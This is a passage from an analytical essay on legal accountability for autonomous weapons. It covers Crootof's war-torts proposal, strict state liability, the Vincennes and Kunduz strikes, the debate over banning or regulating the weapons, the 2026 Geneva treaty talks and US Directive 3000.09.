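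Much of the law needed to hold states responsible already exists. A state that breaches its international obligations owes full reparation, which can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or an apology. Crootof would attribute an autonomous weapon's acts to the state that fields it, whether the weapon is treated as a soldier or as equipment. This avoids Spadaro's dispute with Buchan and Tsagourias.

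Crootof would also make liability strict, so that nobody has to prove the state was careless. *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, explains that inscrutable algorithms and unpredictable adaptation make it hard to show intent or negligence by developers, commanders or anyone else. Crootof adds that strict liability affects how often a state uses a weapon, as well as how carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful army's weapon unlawfully destroys a vehicle once in 2,000 missions, and that compensation comes to $10 million each time. Under a negligence rule, the army pays nothing because it was careful, so it has no financial reason to fly less. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $5,000 a mission, so it should fly only missions worth at least that much on top of their other costs.

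Victims often cannot afford to sue a foreign state, and their own government may have political reasons not to. Crootof therefore suggests that independent officials, whom she calls International Representative Plaintiffs, bring cases on behalf of the people harmed. Individuals and states could petition these officials to take up a case.

She prefers a treaty that would create a special tribunal. The International Court of Justice could hear claims only if the states involved consented. When she wrote, 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and China, France, Russia and the United States did not. She thinks states might accept a tribunal limited to autonomous weapons because it would not expose them to other kinds of suits. The treaty could also require states to open their own courts to claims, which might mean waiving immunity. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024)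 supports such a change, arguing that the policy considerations behind states' near-blanket immunity do not justify it.

### The families' claim

If the second commander's weapon destroys the bus, a representative plaintiff could bring the families' case under Crootof's scheme without having to show who was negligent. The state would pay the families, but the commander might keep his job. Under Margulies's standard, if the law adopted it, he could go to prison and the families might receive nothing. Crootof's tribunal could also ignore whether the commander's neglect made any difference, whereas a criminal court would struggle with a case in which proper supervision would not have saved anyone.

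Even under strict liability, the families in the first commander's case might not be paid. The 2016 scheme does not require them to prove carelessness, but it does require a serious violation of international humanitarian law. Crootof (2022) notes in *The Case for War Torts* that this law excuses mistakes that are reasonable both objectively and subjectively. If a tribunal treated the commander's strike as such a mistake, it would find no violation and the state would owe nothing. The state would have to pay if the tribunal instead attributed the machine's choice directly to the state and looked only at the result. Crootof's 2016 examples, which include a weapon that sinks a cruise ship, suggest that she had the second approach in mind, but a defendant state would surely argue for the first.

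### Whether states would pay

States have often refused to accept responsibility for civilian deaths. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction and in 1996 settled for $61.8 million without admitting fault.

Crootof takes some encouragement from this case. The United States offered to compensate the families soon after the attack but resisted the accusation of a crime. She infers that states object more to moral blame than to paying, and might welcome liability that separated the two. States also make many voluntary payments. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to their families, between 2001 and spring 2007. But a state that pays voluntarily decides whom to pay and how much, and it would give up that control by joining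 her treaty.

International environmental law is a discouraging precedent for war torts. States have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border damage, but few have entered into force. Crootof answers that polluting states could choose to have no liability. She expects that after an autonomous weapon causes a massacre, public outcry would push courts to expand criminal liability, which would give states a reason to accept war torts first. This prediction has had little support so far. In 2025, Bo knew of no prosecutions over such weapons, so states risk little by refusing.

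### What money cannot do

Human Rights Watch objects that compensation does not condemn or deter as punishment does, and this objection is harder to answer. Crootof replies that the state is the right party to deter, since it buys the weapons and decides how to use them. An acknowledgement of fault can also matter to victims. After an American military jet cut a cable-car line in Italy in 1998 and killed twenty people, Senator Charles Robb urged the United States to pay the families because doing so would show that the country accepted "complete responsibility".

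But these replies are in tension with her argument about why states would agree. She expects states to pay more readily if payment carries no moral blame, but such payments cannot express the condemnation that Human Rights Watch wants. She has to answer that nobody deserves condemnation in the hard case. That is plausible for the first commander, but it is true of the second only if his neglect fell short of recklessness, and even then many of the families would disagree.

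The deterrent effect is also uncertain. Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023), reports that Crootof's later work doubts that war torts would directly make states more careful and relies on indirect effects instead. In *The Case for War Torts*, Crootof argues that a central system for reporting claims would show militaries and their critics where civilian harm comes from, and that they could use this information to prevent more of it.

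### From autonomous weapons to all weapons

In a later article with the same main title, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extends the idea well beyond autonomous weapons, proposing that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether the act that caused it was lawful or unlawful. The families in the first commander's case would then have a claim even if the strike was a reasonable mistake. Families whose bus was hit by a crewed aircraft would have one too, which resolves a problem with the narrower scheme, since it would be odd to compensate people only when the weapon was autonomous.

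Her reason is that civilians rarely receive anything under current law. When one state pays another for breaching the laws of war, the victims have no right to a share, and states often waive their citizens' claims in peace treaties. By the end of 2022 the International Criminal Court had ordered reparations in three cases, but it required individual compensatory payments in only one. The defendant in that case could not afford them, so a trust fund paid. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, write that states still owe nothing for lawful harm and that victims of unlawful harm often receive no compensation either.

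The wider scheme is less definite than the original. Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, compares tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts as places to bring claims. She had earlier described a possible hybrid, modelled on the American fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, in which claimants could choose between a quick payment and a suit against a particular state. According to Abraham, her 2022 article also leaves open whether individuals or only their governments could claim, and whether liability should be strict. Abraham thinks that allowing only governments to claim would remove much of the benefit, since politics would again decide which victims were paid.

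Abraham's deeper objection is that tort law comes from peacetime, when people are generally not allowed to injure one another, whereas the law of war permits some killing. If a state must compensate civilians for a lawful attack, he says, the law treats the same deaths both as permissible and as wrongs that require reparation. Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate*, had warned in 2009 that something close to strict liability would probably disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. Crootof answers that in domestic law, someone may lawfully put on a fireworks display and still have to pay the people it injures. Abraham replies that the liability there is for wrongly injuring someone, not for the lawful display. There is no contradiction, however, if the payment does not imply a wrong, as in the vaccine scheme that Human Rights Watch considered. Abraham accepts that an administrative no-fault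 scheme alongside a fault-based one would ease some of his concerns. Such a scheme would also move the wider proposal further from accountability in Human Rights Watch's sense.

### Using both

In principle, a state can pay the families while a court tries the commander. Crootof says that one act can be both a war crime and a war tort, just as an assault can be both a crime and a tort under domestic law. The two proposals conflict only where Margulies would convict someone whose negligence fell short of recklessness. An army could avoid that conflict by enforcing dynamic diligence through discipline, as Kraska's broader idea of accountability allows, and leaving recklessness and intent to the criminal courts.

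Existing law also links the two. Spadaro points out that a state can be responsible for failing to take the precautions in Article 57, even though that failure is not in itself an international crime. If states accepted dynamic diligence as part of those precautions, the second commander's neglect would be evidence against his government as well as against him. Under strict liability, compensation would not require that evidence, but it would still help in deciding whether to discipline him and how to prevent another strike.

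In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that international humanitarian law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Davit Khachatryan responds that resolutions do not restrain machines, and that human actors, including commanders, must remain responsible for using them lawfully. Crootof's scheme could weaken that responsibility if governments treated payment as a substitute for holding individuals accountable. The United States paid compensation for Flight 655, but as Crootof notes, no one on the ship or in the Navy was ever publicly punished. A treaty on war torts would therefore need to ensure that criminal and disciplinary investigations continue after the state has paid.

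## A ban or regulation

Margulies prefers regulating autonomous weapons to banning them, because a ban could lead to civilian deaths too. He thinks machines may avoid some of the errors that anger, fear and cognitive flaws cause in soldiers, and a ban would give up that benefit. So even if Human Rights Watch is right that no court could convict anyone when an autonomous weapon destroys a bus by mistake, it does not follow that states should ban the weapon.

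The crew of the *Vincennes* made a cognitive error in 1988. As Flight 655 approached, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, although the ship's radar system had recorded it climbing. The sailors expected an attack and misread the data to fit that expectation. A machine without that expectation would not have made this mistake, though it could have made others.

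### Counting unpunished mistakes

The strength of the accountability gap as an argument for a ban depends partly on how one measures the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers on a certain kind of mission hit ten civilian vehicles a year, eight by honest mistake and two in crimes for which a court could convict a soldier. Autonomous weapons on the same missions hit five vehicles, and a court could convict nobody for those strikes. The share of strikes with nobody to convict rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but the number of such strikes falls from eight to five.

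Heller's test, that the gap matters only if it is larger than the one for human soldiers, gives opposite answers on these two measures. The number seems the better measure. Deterrence is valuable because it prevents deaths, and fewer people die. Retribution doesn't apply to a faulty classifier, because a classifier isn't a wrongdoer. But the number may rise above five. An army has less reason to correct the weapon's errors if nobody has to answer for them, and it may fly more missions because it risks no crew.

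In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller gives a general reason to expect fewer errors from machines. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends. Drawing on psychological research, he describes how bias, emotion and exhaustion distort real soldiers' decisions, especially in combat. His argument is close to Margulies's and has the same limit, because evidence that people do a task badly doesn't show that a machine does it better.

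Bo's reply to Heller, in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in May 2025, was that one accountability gap is no reason to accept another.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew mistook it for another building. The aircraft had taken off early, without the list of protected sites that would have identified the hospital, and its link for messages and video failed in flight. The coordinates of the intended target led the crew to an open field, so they looked for a building that fitted the target's description and chose the hospital. About a minute before firing, they gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had access to the list, but nobody there noticed the match.

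The US military's investigation, released in April 2016, found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, through measures such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. It brought no criminal charges, explaining that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

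Heller is right that a gap already exists, since people made every decision that night and no court tried any of them. But the causes of the strike fit Bo's account better than the idea that one pilot made an honest mistake. The early take-off, the missing list, the broken link and the inattentive headquarters were all failures in how the military ran the operation. If an autonomous aircraft had hit the hospital in the same way, the military could still have disciplined the planners and headquarters staff, but fewer people could have answered for the strike because there would have been no crew.

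Kunduz also bears on what a ban would give up. The headquarters had a chance to review the target, a safeguard that supporters of human control value, but the review failed. Software could have compared the coordinates with the list almost instantly. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect such software, because it only advises people and doesn't select and attack targets by itself. The benefit Margulies wants to keep is therefore smaller than it first appears, since a ban would give up only the improvements that require leaving the decision to the machine, for instance because a person would be too slow or too frightened to act on a warning.

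### Crootof's doubts about a ban

Crootof opposes a ban mainly because she thinks it is unlikely to work. By her definition, several armies already have autonomous weapons and find them useful. Supporters of a ban often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army relied on such lasers. In a 2015 essay, Crootof called this a poor precedent. Blinding lasers were a narrow kind of weapon with limited military value, whereas autonomy can be added to many kinds of weapon and may offer large advantages.

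Margulies also thinks a ban may do harm. If the states most likely to misuse autonomous weapons refused to join, the more careful armies would lose weapons that might spare civilians. A long campaign for a ban could delay rules for the weapons already in service.

Other weapons treaties partly support her argument. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. But many members of both treaties have destroyed their stockpiles, so a ban can reduce the number of weapons even if the largest powers stay out.

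There may still be time to ban autonomous weapons before they are widely used. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but armies have not yet deployed them widely.

### What the Campaign asks for now

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, demanded a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons when it began in 2013. In 2019 it published a more detailed treaty proposal. Under it, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. They would regulate the rest by requiring meaningful human control. People would need to understand and influence each use of force to a sufficient degree, though there is no agreement on what degree is sufficient.

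The Campaign accepts regulation of some autonomous weapons, although its public language can suggest otherwise. Its 2026 news item *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* links to a policy calling for "new international law to ensure human control over force" and to a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots". Human Rights Watch (2024) still called for a new treaty "to ban them".

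The Campaign's strongest arguments do not depend on criminal liability. One is that weapons that target people through sensor data treat them as patterns to match, which the Campaign calls digital dehumanisation and opposes even when the match is correct. It also warns that such weapons could reinforce racial bias. That warning is a good reply to anyone who looks only at total casualties, because a weapon could kill fewer civilians overall while making more mistakes about one group.

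The other main argument for a ban concerns what happens when many states and armed groups have the weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes the UN's concerns about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". Margulies's standard does little to address these dangers, because even if a commander supervises her own weapon perfectly, her government's purchase of it can push a rival to buy one too.

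The Campaign's position is now much closer to Margulies's than the terms "ban" and "regulation" suggest. Both could accept a ship's automatic defence against missiles if the crew supervised it properly. They still disagree about weapons that target people. The Campaign would prohibit these however carefully a commander supervised them, whereas Margulies would allow a machine to act without intervention if it did the job at least as well as a person.

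The bus case falls between these positions, because the weapon targets vehicles and the vehicles have people in them. In a similar two-part proposal in 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested limiting the weapons that remain lawful to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places without civilians. The second limit would rule out a road that carries buses. Margulies might allow the mission if the weapon referred doubtful vehicles to a human for review. Human Rights Watch would reply, as it did about cluster munitions, that armies under pressure will stretch any permission to use the weapon.

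### The treaty talks in 2026

The talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that deals with particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to use the treaty's review conference in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons.

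Most states have supported some international action on the weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that created a new forum to discuss them. A year later its disarmament committee called on the convention's members to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the full Assembly's vote on 1 December 2025 as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states supported another resolution. None of these resolutions obliges a state to give up a weapon, and the states that voted for talks do not necessarily support a ban.

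The United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Shortly before the review conference, 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under their plan, an expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*. By the time of the conference, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

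The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* is the most detailed account of the negotiations. Its author, Løvold (2026), works for Lex International, a group that advocates binding rules. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another passage suggested that the result would mostly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only where necessary.

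Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but the instrument no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

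Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, also presented it as a success after more than ten years of talks. ABC News reports that Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The criticism seems fair, since the agreement sets a date for finishing the work but does not commit states to any rule, and any member can still block a decision because decisions require consensus.

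The deleted phrase matters to Margulies as well as to the Campaign. "Prohibitions" would have covered weapons that states give up entirely, and "restrictions" could have included duties to supervise the others. Russia objected to both. The main obstacle in Geneva was therefore that some military powers refused to commit to binding rules of either kind, not that supporters of a ban and supporters of regulation disagreed.

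Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider talks outside the convention. States took that route for landmines and cluster munitions, and it would remove the Russian and American vetoes. But it could also produce the kind of treaty Crootof doubts, one without the states most able to build the weapons. The treaty's members could still adopt strict supervision rules for their own forces and refuse to buy or host weapons that did not meet them.

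### What American policy requires

Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to leave controls to individual states. The Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is flexible and does not mean that a person must approve every strike.

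Several of its requirements resemble Margulies's. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the system changes in use, for example through machine learning, the military must test it again. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

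The directive puts more weight on decisions before deployment than Margulies does. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need. Some defensive systems with human supervision, such as those that protect ships and bases from sudden attack, are exempt. Margulies relies more on the override and regular reviews after deployment. A procedure for switching functions off is weaker than a guaranteed override, because it may be useless once the weapon has lost contact with its operator.

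In the bus case, the second commander's neglect would probably breach the directive's duty of care. The directive sets no criminal penalty, but American military law makes dereliction of duty an offence even when it results from neglect. A court-martial could therefore try him without deciding whether the weapon was his subordinate or whether he intended to kill civilians, and so avoid the main legal obstacles to Margulies's standard.

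Accountability under national policy alone depends on the military's willingness to prosecute its own officers. After Kunduz, investigators found serious failures by identifiable people, but the military disciplined them administratively instead of prosecuting them. A government could do the same after an autonomous weapon hit a bus. It could also rewrite its policy, or waive parts of it, without asking any other state. A treaty could require investigations and make the duties harder to abandon, whether it banned some of the weapons or only regulated them.
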